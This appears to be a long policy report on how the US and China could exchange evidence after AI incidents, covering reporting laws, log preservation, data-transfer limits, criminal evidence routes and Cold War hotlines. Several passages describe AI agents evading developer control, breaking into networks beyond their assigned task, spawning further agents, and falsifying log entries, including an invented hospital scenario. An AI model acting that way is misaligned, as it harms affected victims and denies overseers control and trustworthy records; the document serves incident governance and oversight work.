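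An assessor using the flowchart first checks that AI helped to cause the incident and that the system is in scope, then looks for any of a few events that call for immediate escalation. If there are none, the assessor considers whether the incident is part of a pattern, how severe the harm is, whether it could spread across borders or be reversed, and whether the incident was a near miss. The result is escalation, an alert that passes on information or offers help, or no action. When Gomez and colleagues tried the flowchart on ten documented incidents, five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. They admit that other assessors might have judged some cases differently.

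The exercise revealed three designs that make reporting rules miss incidents. One is requiring confirmed harm, because the developer can usually see the danger but not the harm that follows. If somebody steals a model's weights, for example, the company may know within hours, but the harm happens later, on computers it cannot see. A government that waits for proof of harm may therefore hear about the theft too late to prevent any. Gomez and colleagues want immediate escalation for the theft of a dangerous model's weights, for expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and for an AI system that has evaded its developer's control.

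Other rules assess each incident separately and miss harm that accumulates. The breaches of at least five Australian government websites might each have looked minor, but together they pointed to a common fault. Gomez and colleagues would group small incidents that share a cause and fall within a set period. A third kind of rule uses legal categories that nobody can apply quickly. Under the AI Act, a serious incident can include an infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights. An engineer on night duty cannot test for that, so regulators would need to agree on measurable substitutes beforehand. Another version of the paper adds a fourth problem, which is that rules built around single events miss continuous harms.

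The OpenAI cases support the objection to waiting for harm. The company's first alert came about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, when nobody outside OpenAI had reported any damage. The Medicare breach might never have met a harm threshold, because OpenAI found no evidence of access to patient records. But even a trigger for agents that evade control works only if the developer notices the evasion, which OpenAI did not do in June.

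Gomez and colleagues left intent out of their criteria because assessors can rarely establish it at the start and do not need it to decide whether to escalate. Leaving it out is just as important between rivals. International health rules likewise apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. Elmgren and Koh propose keeping clearly adversarial incidents off the US-China channel, which is compatible with this approach if officials treat an incident as eligible until they have good evidence of an attack.

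*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a stricter system for domestic reporting. Before releasing a frontier model in the United States, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model does not pose certain extreme risks. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in that document. For example, if a developer had claimed that its model cannot help a non-expert attack the electricity grid, and then discovered a user getting such help, it would have to tell a government agency within 24 hours, even if the power supply had not been disrupted.

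Ortega based the deadline on those in other dangerous industries. American nuclear operators must report incidents within one to 24 hours, depending on severity, and laboratories have 24 hours to report that an organism has escaped containment. Airlines must report accidents immediately. Under his proposal, developers could telephone or fill in a short form with the events leading up to the incident, its effects and the steps taken so far. Afterwards the agency could demand documents and access to the model to find the cause.

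The definition is clearer than one that depends on harm, but Ortega concedes that it would encourage developers to make as few claims as possible. His scheme also applies only to models in public use, so it might not have covered agents in OpenAI's internal runs. The 24 hours begin only when the developer discovers the incident. In the Medicare case, the notice would have been due by 13 August, four weeks before OpenAI's email but almost eight weeks after the break-in. It would have gone to the US government, which would then have had to decide whether to tell the Australian government.

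### What existing frameworks leave out

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a workshop of NIST, the American standards agency, describes them. Information sharing is a continuous exchange among companies, researchers and governments to learn from one another. Incident reporting is a formal notice, usually from a company to an authority, within a fixed period after an incident. Incident response is containing the damage and recovering from it, with the people involved communicating in several directions as events unfold.

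An evidence exchange between governments would need parts of incident reporting, incident response and information sharing. It would begin with a formal notice, as in incident reporting, but the receiving government would then have to be able to ask questions and send back its own records, as in incident response. Both steps would rely on definitions established through information sharing before the incident. According to the slides, deadlines should also not be too short for thorough analysis. This seems to conflict with Ortega's 24 hours, but the two are largely compatible if the first message does not have to contain any analysis.

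The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025) lists 29 common criteria for describing an incident and leaves countries free to respond under their own laws. It is meant to help policymakers understand incidents in different settings, identify high-risk systems, and assess risks and their effects on people and the planet. The American and Chinese governments could use such a list to agree on what a notification should contain. Participants at the London meeting suggested guidance on using the framework and secure channels for incidents that affect several countries. The Future Society, which organised the meeting, notes that the meeting's recommendations had notable support but were not a consensus.

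These schemes were not designed for a receiver who suspects the sender ordered the attack. A common form makes two accounts easier to compare, but it doesn't make what a government writes in it more credible. For a crisis between rivals, the form would need to cite records the receiver can check, list the facts that are still unknown, and let the receiver reply with contradictory evidence.

### Four deliveries

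How quickly governments exchange evidence should depend on what the receiving government has to decide. Officials must decide within hours whether to disconnect a network, but they can take weeks to decide on compensation. Waiting to send all the evidence together would delay the decision about the network.

| Delivery | When | Contents | Decision it helps with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | Minutes or hours after recognising the incident | Known events and effects, steps taken, unknowns, worst case, a contact, a hash of the saved logs | Whether to disconnect systems |
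| Technical indicators | Within a day | Network addresses, account names, file hashes, exact times | Where else to search |
| Selected logs | Within days | Instructions, inputs and tool calls for the runs in question | Whether to treat it as an attack |
| Full investigation file | Within weeks | Complete timeline, cause, changes made, results of repeat tests | Compensation, and whether the risk remains |

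None of the published proposals sets out this whole timetable. The three main items in the notification come from Ortega's form. His 24-hour deadline is a reasonable outer limit, though a government should be able to send a few lines much sooner. The division between a short report and fuller records on request follows Ezell and colleagues, who would include redacted logs in the report and keep complete ones for investigators. The separate delivery for defenders, the other deadlines and the matching of records to decisions are a synthesis.

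The idea of stating the worst case is adapted from Gomez and colleagues, who score the share of damage that is irreversible on a scale from 0 to 1. Assessors start with the highest score that the first reports allow and revise it as they learn more. A government notifying a rival will be tempted to offer reassurance instead. In the Medicare case, a sentence naming what nobody had yet ruled out would have been more useful to Australian officials than OpenAI's assurance about patient records.

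Gomez and colleagues also explain why a shutdown record doesn't prove that the danger is over. Technicians can usually tell within hours whether they have stopped the harmful process, but it may take days or weeks to establish whether the developer has regained control of the system, because an agent may have started other agents or somebody may have copied the weights. The first notification should therefore state only that the company has stopped a particular run, and any broader assurance should come later.

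For the investigation file, Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping whatever is needed to repeat the incident, including the exact model version, the surrounding software, and settings such as the random seed. This is a reason to store a withdrawn model securely instead of deleting it. A rival government is unlikely to get direct access to the model, but it could propose tests for the developer to run.

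### The hospital case from the first message to the last

In the invented hospital case, the agent logs in at 02:17 UTC. By six o'clock, technicians in B have traced the intrusion, and their government contacts A. The company finds the run at 07:20. The shutdown at the hospital is already complete, so its staff copy the logs and the agent's memory before they suspend the run at 07:32. At nine, A sends a message:

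```
what       An agent run by a company in A entered a hospital
           network in B at 02:17 UTC and shut down a records system.
done       Run 58213 suspended at 07:32. Logs saved.
unknown    Why the agent left its test. Whether other runs took part.
worst case Patient files copied out of B. Other hospitals affected.
log hash   (64 characters)
contact    Duty officer and company engineer, both on call
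```

A does not call the intrusion an accident in the message, because it has only the company's word for that. B can still act on the message by keeping the hospital offline and warning others to watch for the same traffic.

By evening, A has sent the technical indicators, including two server addresses, the account names the agent tried and a list of 14 machines it contacted in B. One of the machines belongs to a clinic that had noticed nothing. B replies that the hospital recorded another login at 03:02, from an address not on A's list. This is awkward for A, but it gives the company something specific to look for.

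On the third day B asks for the full log of run 58213 and for the log of whatever caused the second login. The company discovers that its agent had handed the file copying to a second agent, run 58219, which nobody had stopped until that morning. A sends both logs. The operator had told the agent to test the company's own records software on a test server, and the agent's reasoning shows that it mistook the hospital's system for a copy of that server. It had shut down the records system because the files kept changing while it was copying them. The times in the logs do not match the hospital's records until technicians realise that the hospital's clock is four minutes slow.

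B can use the hash in A's message to check the first log but not the second, because the company had not found run 58219 when it computed the hash. If the company had hashed all its agents' logs for that night, whether or not they looked relevant, B could have checked both. B's officials still think an accident is more likely than an attack, and they decide not to retaliate while the investigation continues.

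The investigation file arrives in the fifth week. It identifies the cause, a test network that could reach the internet, and describes how the company closed the gap. The company has also repeated the task 50 times with the same build and settings, in a closed copy of the network with the test server switched off. In nine of those runs, the agent went looking for another machine. At B's request, the company did 50 more runs with the server switched on, and the agent never left its target. A government that had ordered the attack could have faked these results, so B's experts watched the second set of runs by video and chose the random seeds themselves.

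The file includes the hash of the model's weights and a record that the company has deleted its copies of the patient files. B cannot check the deletion, so the hospital warns its patients that their records may still be in circulation.

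## Who holds the logs, and may they be sent abroad?

In the hospital case, one company trained the model, set the task and kept the logs, so the government of A knew whom to ask. Many real agents involve more parties. Suppose a logistics firm in country C had built the agent and rented the model through a cloud provider. The firm would hold the agent's instructions and the replies to its tool calls, and the cloud provider would hold network records, perhaps on servers in a fourth country. The developer in A might hold the prompts and the model's outputs, or it might hold nothing, because some cloud platforms do not pass customers' prompts on to developers. The government of A could send B only what it could obtain from companies within its reach. Even if A acted honestly, the evidence it sent might lack the agent's instructions, which B would most want to see.

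The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, may have no logs. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, a Project Syndicate commentary, that a company sees far less of how people use or misuse a model once it has published the weights. Chinese developers publish many of their strongest models this way, so after an incident involving a Chinese model, Beijing may find that no Chinese company has any record of it.

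Lee and Hedlin's main warning is that the leading AI companies in both countries do not currently supply the information the channel would need. They argue that each government has to address this before it can send data across the Pacific.

### What companies must keep and report

The European Union has the most explicit rules on logs. Under Article 12 of its AI Act, high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or in running critical infrastructure, must record events automatically so that others can later trace how the system worked. Both the provider (Article 19) and the organisation using the system (Article 26) must keep these logs for at least six months. Under Article 73, the provider must report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. It may not alter the system in a way that could hamper an investigation before telling those authorities.

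Companies were supposed to follow these rules from August 2026. The EU's Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect that July, postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so it will have little effect until those duties apply.

The agents that OpenAI was testing would probably not have counted as high-risk anyway. Separate EU rules require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and a voluntary Code of Practice gives the details. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, companies that sign the code must report within two to 15 days, depending on severity, and include a timeline, the chain of events, the model's part in them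 and an analysis of the cause. The company sends the report to European authorities, and a foreign government could learn a lot from it if they shared it. However, the report describes the evidence without including the logs.

| Rule | What companies must keep or hand over | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Event logs, for at least six months | Deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure |
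| EU Code of Practice, most capable general-purpose models | Incident documentation, for at least five years | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, updates every four weeks, final report within 60 days of resolution |
| California's SB 53 | A short statement to the state | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) and Illinois' SB 315 | Little more than a date and a summary | The same four kinds | New York: about 72 hours |
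| US federal law | No AI-specific rule | No AI-specific rule | None |
| China's network-security rules | Network logs, for at least six months | Cybersecurity incidents above a set level of severity | 1 to 4 hours |

The American state laws set a much higher bar for what counts as an incident. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that California, New York and Illinois use identical definitions, and three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm. In California's version, theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or injury. The third kind is catastrophic harm, which means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars in damage.

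Summaries of these laws can make them sound broader than they are. For example, GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* lists weight theft and loss of control among the events that California requires companies to report, but leaves out the condition about harm. Gomez and colleagues would escalate the theft of a dangerous model immediately, but a Californian developer that discovered such a theft might have no duty to tell even its own state until somebody was hurt.

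The fourth kind of incident requires no harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena applied this to the Hugging Face break-in in July and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it. At the time, nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The outside investigators have since found falsified log entries, which makes deception easier to show. The catastrophic-risk condition is still hard to meet because the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

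Arnold and Llerena object more broadly that the law requires a company to report an incident only once it knows a great deal about it, even though governments want reports in order to learn these things. They propose requiring a brief report for a much wider range of events and giving officials the power to investigate further.

Even when a state law applies, it produces little that a government could send abroad. California requires a report to include the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved the developer's internal use of a model. The law lets the state pass the report to the federal government but does not list foreign governments as recipients. Arnold and Llerena add that some state laws restrict officials from sharing what they learn from companies' assessments of their internal use of AI, where the first signs of trouble may appear.

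Lee and Hedlin found no federal law or regulation that specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Two bills that would have helped, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act, have stalled in Congress. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September commits them to finding and fixing safety problems, but it sets no deadline for reporting and does not require them to tell a regulator. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) contrasts AI with aviation and medical devices, where federal agencies already track failures. A 2022 law provides for a 72-hour deadline for reporting major cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, but it puts the duty on the organisation under attack. If an AI agent broke into an American hospital's systems, for example, the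 hospital would have to report it, but the agent's developer would not.

China's deadlines are the shortest. Since November 2025, measures from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet and much of AI, have given operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report a cybersecurity incident, central government bodies two hours, and other network operators four. The duty begins at the second-lowest of four severity levels, and direct losses of 5 million yuan (about $700,000) are enough to put an incident at that level. Operators must also report what they know about the cause and the route of the attack.

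These measures were written for damage to networks, though. If a Chinese company's agent broke into a hospital abroad and damaged nothing in China, the four-hour reporting deadline probably would not apply. The network logs that Chinese law requires would show connections and times, but not prompts or reasoning. China's 2023 rules on generative AI also require providers to report unlawful content and misuse by users. The Future of Life Institute notes that these duties concern the integrity of information and are not directly linked to catastrophic risks.

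The institute also reviewed companies' voluntary commitments and found no published framework from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind for reporting serious incidents. The Chinese developer Z.ai told the institute that it had set up a 24-hour protocol and contacts for reaching government agencies about specific risks, but no outsider appears to have tested this claim.

An evidence exchange depends more on the rules about what companies must preserve than on reporting law, and the preservation rules are even weaker. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements for stopping a system, and none fully specified what a company must preserve when it does so. A developer could therefore shut down an agent, report the incident on time and still have lost the record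 of why it happened.

### Which office would send the evidence?

A government that has obtained the logs still needs an office that can read them, decide what to release and answer the other side's questions. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written in mid-2026, describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, with little overlap between the people who know how to test advanced models and the officials who have the power to make decisions about them.

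| Possible sender | What it could contribute | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| US State Department | Diplomatic contacts and a round-the-clock message centre | Little experience of testing models |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | The government's largest pool of expertise in testing frontier models; agreements with five developers | Cannot compel a company to hand over anything |
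| US National Security Agency | Expertise in AI and cyber operations | An intelligence agency, so a hard messenger for Beijing to trust |
| US Treasury | Leadership of the current talks, access to the president | Small staff, no traditional role in AI |
| Chinese Foreign Ministry | The natural counterpart of the State Department | No technical capacity, no authority over other ministries |
| CAC | Power over AI companies, security assessments of models, incident reports | Shares oversight with several ministries |
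| Chinese Ministry of Public Security | Powers to investigate cybercrime | A police body, which raises questions about how it would use the evidence |
| Chinese research institutes | Experience of testing models | No power to inspect a company's records |

Elmgren and Koh suggest pairing a diplomatic office with a technical one. In the US, the State Department would lead with support from CAISI, possibly in a joint centre with a director from State and a deputy from CAISI. In China, the Foreign Ministry would work with the CAC, or the CAC would lead so that technical messages reach experts sooner. They say the CAC, which is both a state agency and an organ of the Communist Party, should take part as a state agency.

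The pairing is sensible, but each half has weaknesses. CAISI's agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI are voluntary and cover model testing. An agreement to let officials test a model before release gives them no right to the logs of an internal run that went wrong. According to Lee and Hedlin, the centre's annual budget is $15 million, while its British counterpart's is almost $90 million. They call the centre CAISSI, a newer name that includes the president's word "superintelligence".

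Elmgren and Koh consider the CAC technically fluent, but Lee and Hedlin think that some Chinese agencies are not fluent enough, and that many of the most experienced people work at private research institutes with no authority to inspect a company's internal records. Both could be right, since an agency that is good at judging a chatbot's content may have little experience with the logs of an agent that attacks networks. The CAC could at least order a company to hand over its records and have an institute read them. CAISI has people who can read such records, but it has no power to demand them.

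Staff turnover adds to the American problem. The Asia Society reports that the White House removed a new head of CAISI in April 2026, four days into the job, because he had worked for Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told the centre to pause publication of its model evaluations. The Office of the National Cyber Director had been trying to become the lead agency for frontier models, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump has since replaced its director after a series of technology outages. An evidence line needs named contacts who know one another and the equipment, and neither government can count on having the same people in those roles a year later.

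The same report covers Trump's announcement on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. He gave no details, so it is unclear whether the guardrails would include any duty to report or preserve evidence.

The US government has also created a Super Intelligence Force, which Lee and Hedlin say is developing ways to report AI breaches and other incidents to the government. The force is not a regulator, so someone with legal powers would have to carry out its recommendations. Lee and Hedlin suggest that China set up something similar.

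### Should better reporting come first?

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, has published the most direct objection to a channel between governments. In *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, Al-Sayed (2026) compares such a channel with the centres through which Washington and Moscow exchange notices about nuclear arms. Each government uses those centres to report on its own missiles and tests, so it already has and understands the facts it sends. In AI, companies have the facts, and Al-Sayed argues that copying the nuclear model is pointless unless governments also regulate AI companies and hold them to account.

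Her practical point is that governments learned of some of the recent break-ins only because companies chose to report them. Australia learned of the Medicare breach from an email that OpenAI chose to send. Her political point is that a channel between governments shifts attention away from the developer. If Washington apologises to Beijing for an American agent and Beijing accepts, the diplomatic matter is closed, and the company may never have to explain why its test network was connected to the internet.

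Elmgren and Koh had answered the practical part several months earlier. They accept that reporting within both countries is underdeveloped and that a government that knows too little about its own companies could cause confusion. But a channel takes time to set up, and the risks are growing quickly. They would build the channel and the reporting systems at the same time, because governments that wait for mature reporting may wait too long. A voluntary channel also requires few resources, so it is reasonable to build one even if it carries little information at first.

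Whether this reply succeeds depends on what a poorly informed government would say over the line. Saying nothing does no harm, but a confident message that turns out to be wrong could do a lot. If Washington had assured Beijing on 1 July that no American agents were misbehaving, because OpenAI sincerely said so, Beijing would have remembered that assurance three weeks later. Governments can manage this risk by stating in each message where their facts come from, for example that the company has given them a summary but they have not seen the logs. With that rule, the case for starting now is stronger than the case for waiting.

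The political part of the objection is harder to answer, because a channel puts no new pressure on companies and could reduce the pressure they already face. Al-Sayed herself thinks a channel might help, because filling in a standard message would force governments to think about technical procedures and responsibilities, which could lead to broader rules. If the message had a line for "logs obtained from the developer", a government that had to leave it blank every time would be embarrassed. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* gives the absence of private companies from the talks as another reason to doubt that the two sides would use the system effectively.

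The gap also affects countries other than the United States and China. The Berkman Klein Center's *The Case for Cross-Border AI Incident Infrastructure* (2026) announces a report of the same name by The Future Society. The report calls existing ways of sharing cross-border AI risks "inadequate for effective governance" and proposes six pillars for a better system. A country such as Australia, which hosts few frontier developers, depends almost entirely on what companies and governments elsewhere choose to tell it.

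### What may leave the country?

Suppose the government of A now has the full log of the hospital attack. The law may still bar it from sending some of the contents abroad. The obstacles differ by type of information, so a lawyer would go through the log almost line by line.

Personal data is the most common problem. A log can contain customers' prompts, employees' names and the files an agent copied. Even a network address, one of the first things defenders ask for, can count as personal data under EU law. Companies can generally send personal data outside the EU only on certain legal grounds. One of these is an important public interest recognised in EU or national law, which might cover an emergency but is a risky basis for routine transfers.

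US law also restricts what companies can send abroad. A 1986 law limits when communications providers may disclose the contents of customers' messages, and its exception for life-threatening emergencies covers disclosure only to American authorities. Courts have not settled how far the law applies to conversations with AI models. Since 2025, a Justice Department rule has restricted transactions that would give China access to bulk sensitive data about Americans, although it exempts the official business of the US government. Both the law and the rule make it legally safer for a company to give a log to its own government than to send it abroad directly.

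The problem is smaller when a developer was testing its own agent, because the log contains no customers' prompts and most of the personal data comes from the victim's own files. B's hospital already has its patients' records, so few people would object to A returning them to B. A would first have to remove data from victims in other countries.

Governments can usually share a company's trade secrets if the company agrees. If it refuses, American officials need another legal basis, because a federal employee who discloses a company's confidential information without legal authority commits a crime. In the EU, Article 78(5) of the AI Act, which Arnold and Llerena discuss, allows the European Commission and member states to share confidential information with regulators in countries that have signed a confidentiality agreement with them. Allies will probably sign such agreements long before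 rivals do.

Logs of a model's reasoning are especially sensitive between the United States and China. The Straits Times reported that on 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of using the outputs of American models to train their own, a practice called distillation. China rejected the accusation. The chain of thought in a log is the kind of output that such firms would want. A few hundred transcripts would do little to help train a large model, but the developer's lawyers and members of Congress would still object. Officials could ask the developer to release only the passages relevant to intent, or look for technical ways to reveal less of the log.

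Export controls restrict technical information as well as goods. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using two of the company's most capable models. According to Perez, Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. It restored full access on 1 July. An order like this would not obviously stop a government from sending logs abroad, because a log does not give anyone access to a model. But it would stop foreign experts from testing the model to see whether the incident could happen again.

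American export rules on hacking software exempt information that people exchange to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident. A list of addresses, file hashes and exploited flaws, sent so that B can clean up its network, would probably qualify. The exemption would not cover details of how the developer trained the model, but B rarely needs those.

Classified information may enter the evidence package through the government's work. Under an executive order of June 2026, American agencies are to set a classified test for deciding which models have dangerous cyber abilities, and they encourage developers to give them up to 30 days' access before release. The Asia Society explains that the test's threshold is secret because it could reveal what the United States knows about attack and defence. If a tested model later caused an incident, the US government might know how capable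 it was but be unable to tell Beijing. Evidence packages should therefore rely on company records where possible and leave out the government's assessments.

China's best-known restriction, Article 36 of its Data Security Law, forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored in the country to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without the Chinese authorities' approval. In serious cases the fine can reach 5 million yuan. A Chinese developer would therefore need approval to send the FBI logs stored in China, even if the logs would show that it was not at fault.

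Article 36 does not prevent an exchange between governments, because the Chinese government can approve the transfer or send the data itself. The article does not mention foreign ministries or technical agencies, so a company might argue that it can send data to CAISI, which is neither a court nor a police force. Few companies would risk this, because American prosecutors could later obtain the same file. Other Chinese laws protect state secrets and require a security assessment before "important data" goes abroad. In practice, officials in Beijing will decide what a Chinese evidence package contains, and the receiving government will have to allow for that when judging what is missing.

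Before an incident, both governments could give standing approval for sending a short list of items with little commercial or personal content, such as exact times, model versions, shutdown records and hashes of saved logs. An emergency rule could allow them to send network addresses as well. Full logs would still need a decision each time, which is tolerable because the receiver does not need them in the first hours.

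### When the evidence is for a court

If B also wants to prosecute somebody, its police or prosecutors would request the logs through the separate procedures that countries have set up for criminal evidence. These procedures vary widely in speed, and the fastest ones are not available between the United States and China.

| Route | Who can use it | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual legal assistance | Countries with a treaty, including the United States and China since 2001 | Often many months |
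| Second Protocol to the Budapest Convention on cybercrime | Convention members that ratify the protocol; the United States has signed it, while China is outside the convention | 20 days for a provider to give subscriber details and 45 for traffic data once it receives an order; round-the-clock contacts in emergencies |
| EU e-Evidence Regulation (since August 2026) | Authorities in EU countries except Denmark, addressing companies that offer certain services in the EU | 10 days, or 8 hours in an emergency |
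| UN Convention against Cybercrime | Any country that joins, after 40 ratifications; China signed in October 2025, and the United States did not sign at that ceremony | Round-the-clock contacts, no fixed deadline for delivering evidence |

Under mutual legal assistance, a prosecutor's request passes through the justice ministries of both countries, and often through a court, before it reaches the company. An American presidential review group estimated in 2013 that foreign requests to the United States took about ten months on average. A government can also refuse a request if it thinks complying would harm its sovereignty or security, and refusal is likely when the request concerns an agent that may have been working for the state.

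The EU's system is faster because a judge or prosecutor can send an order directly to the company's representative in another member state. If B were an EU country and the hospital's patients were in danger, B's authorities could in principle demand data within eight hours. But the regulation covers providers of communication, storage and similar services to users, so it may not cover the log of a developer's internal test. Both OpenAI cases arose from the company's own runs.

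Several of these routes also let one country ask another to preserve data while it prepares a full request. This may be the most useful part of criminal procedure for an AI incident, because a government can agree to preserve data before deciding whether to share any of it.

A log that is good enough to calm a crisis may be useless in court. A prosecutor has to establish the chain of custody, which is the record of who held the evidence, when, and what they did with it. Someone must also testify about how the company produced the log, and the defence must be able to examine it. Suppose the company in A assembled its package overnight, removed customers' names and had an AI model summarise the longest transcripts. The package might persuade B's ministers not to retaliate, but a defence lawyer would ask what else the company had removed and whether anyone had checked the summary.

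Evidence that prosecutors gathered for a trial may be just as hard to use in a crisis. Countries often require that material sent through legal assistance be used only in the case named in the request, so B's prosecutors might not be allowed to show it to the foreign ministry. American grand jury material is secret, with some exceptions for serious threats. Prosecutors may also want to hide what they know from a suspect, whereas calming a crisis means telling the other government as much as possible within days.

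A developer that volunteers its logs to prevent a conflict may give B's prosecutors the evidence they need to bring a case against it, so its lawyers will advise it to send as little as possible. The two governments could promise never to use the data line's contents in court, which would make companies more open. But that promise would also protect a reckless developer, and Al-Sayed would be right to object.

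A narrower promise would work better. It would bar courts from using the copy sent over the data line, but prosecutors could still request the original through legal assistance. In the hospital case, the company would seal an untouched copy of the log on the first morning, record everyone who handled it, and prepare the package for B from a second copy. When the sealed copy arrived months later, B's court could compare its hash with the one in A's first message.

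## What can be learned from existing crisis links between governments?

Rival governments have run crisis links for more than sixty years. Some carried thousands of routine messages a year and stayed open through a war, while calls on others went unanswered. None was built for AI evidence, but several already carry data as well as words, and two hostile governments have used one to share technical evidence about a cyberattack.

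### Why the first hotline carried text

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet embassy in Washington sent its reports home by commercial telegram. Ruhl quotes the ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, who recalled that his staff could only pray the messenger would go straight to the telegraph office without stopping to chat with a girl. The two governments agreed on a direct link in June 1963.

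The *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963) provided for a hotline that used teleprinters, not the red telephone of popular image. Washington wrote in English and Moscow in Russian, so each government gave the other four sets of machines for its own alphabet, and translators worked at the receiving end. The designers chose text because they thought leaders could too easily misunderstand speech. A written message gave translators time and let advisers study the exact words. A press caption from August 1963, reproduced by Crypto Museum, described the use of both languages as a safeguard against translation errors.

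The two sides encrypted their messages with tapes of random characters, and each side prepared the tapes for the messages it would send. The US government gave its tapes to the Soviet embassy, which took them to Moscow, and the Soviet government did the same with the American embassy. This let the two governments exchange keys in peacetime, through people they could identify, and neither had to reveal the ciphers it used for its own secrets.

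The main cable of the U.S.-Soviet hotline ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit as a backup. A Danish bulldozer driver and a Finnish farmer with a plough each once cut the cable by accident. In 1971 the two governments agreed to add two satellite circuits, one American and one Soviet, with several terminals in each country, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The *Agreement To Expand the U.S.-USSR Direct Communications Link* (1984) added fax machines, so the leaders could also send maps, charts and drawings. Since 2008 the hotline has used e-mail.

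Leaders used the link during the Six-Day War of 1967 and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, among other crises. Ruhl cautions that how much it helped is hard to judge, because most of the messages are classified and nobody can know how the crises would have gone without it.

### The risk reduction centres

The hotline was for leaders to use in an emergency. In 1983 a group led by the US senators Sam Nunn and John Warner proposed a more routine link between two centres, whose staff would watch for dangerous events around the clock. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) describes how negotiations narrowed the centres' role. The senators' group had wanted them to discuss nuclear doctrine and stay in touch during incidents of nuclear terrorism. Under the agreement of September 1987, the centres would mainly transmit the notices that other treaties required. They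 opened in April 1988, one in the US State Department and the other in the Soviet Defence Ministry.

These links have probably lasted partly because their brief is narrow. A treaty specifies which events, such as a missile launch, require a notice and what the notice must contain. The staff on duty fill in the agreed format, send it, and translate what they receive. Gottemoeller and Zhukov point out that these notices are in effect authorised in advance, so no senior official has to approve each one. Staff on both sides also test the line every two hours. The American centre exchanged 1,800 messages with Moscow in its first year, and the two sides later exchanged more than 25,000 notices under the New START treaty alone.

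The centres' equipment has changed much as the hotline's did. According to *Obama used a cybersecurity link for the first time to warn Russia* (2016), on the blog Electrospaces, the centres began with encrypted fax, using random keys stored on floppy disks. In 1995 they moved to encrypted e-mail, with a chat channel for the operators to coordinate. According to TIME, the American centre has two backup sites and connects to Russia through both satellites and undersea cables.

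The centres can also send messages that no treaty requires. On 11 September 2001, the United States raised the alert level of its forces while the military link in the Pentagon was down. The deputy secretary of state, Richard Armitage, used the centre to tell Moscow about the alert, adding, "This is not directed at Russia, this is due to current emergency situations." The message was easy to believe because the reason for the alert was on television. Country A has no such public proof in the hospital case.

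Six years earlier, Norwegian scientists had told the Russian Foreign Ministry that they were about to launch a research rocket, but the notice never reached the officers who ran Russia's early warning system. When they detected the rocket, President Boris Yeltsin put his strategic forces on high alert and spent several minutes considering whether to activate the briefcases used to order a nuclear strike. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think that a notice to the Russian centre, which sits inside the Defence Ministry, would have reached the right people. Nobody can prove that, but Norway's warning was correct and sent in time, and it failed because the Russian government didn't pass it on to the officers who needed it. An AI log could also get stuck in a foreign ministry without the technicians who could read it knowing that it had arrived.

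Routine use kept the line between the United States and Russia open after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, but it did not ensure that Russia kept sharing information. In 2022, the United States sent Russia 1,182 notices under New START and received 891, about as many as in earlier years. Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023. The United States kept sending notices until June, hoping to revive the treaty, but TIME reported that officials expected Russia's total for the year to fall below 10% of its 2019 level. Staff on both sides kept exchanging test messages, and Russia still gave notice of ballistic missile launches.

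### The cyber links of 2013 and their use in 2016

In June 2013, the United States and Russia agreed on three separate links for cyber incidents. The White House's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation on Information and Communications Technology Security* sets out the division:

- The two countries' computer emergency response teams, which help organisations deal with attacks, would regularly exchange technical indicators of malicious software that seemed to come from the other's territory.
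- The risk reduction centres would carry formal inquiries about incidents of national concern.
- A secure voice line would connect the White House's cybersecurity coordinator with the deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council if a crisis needed direct handling.

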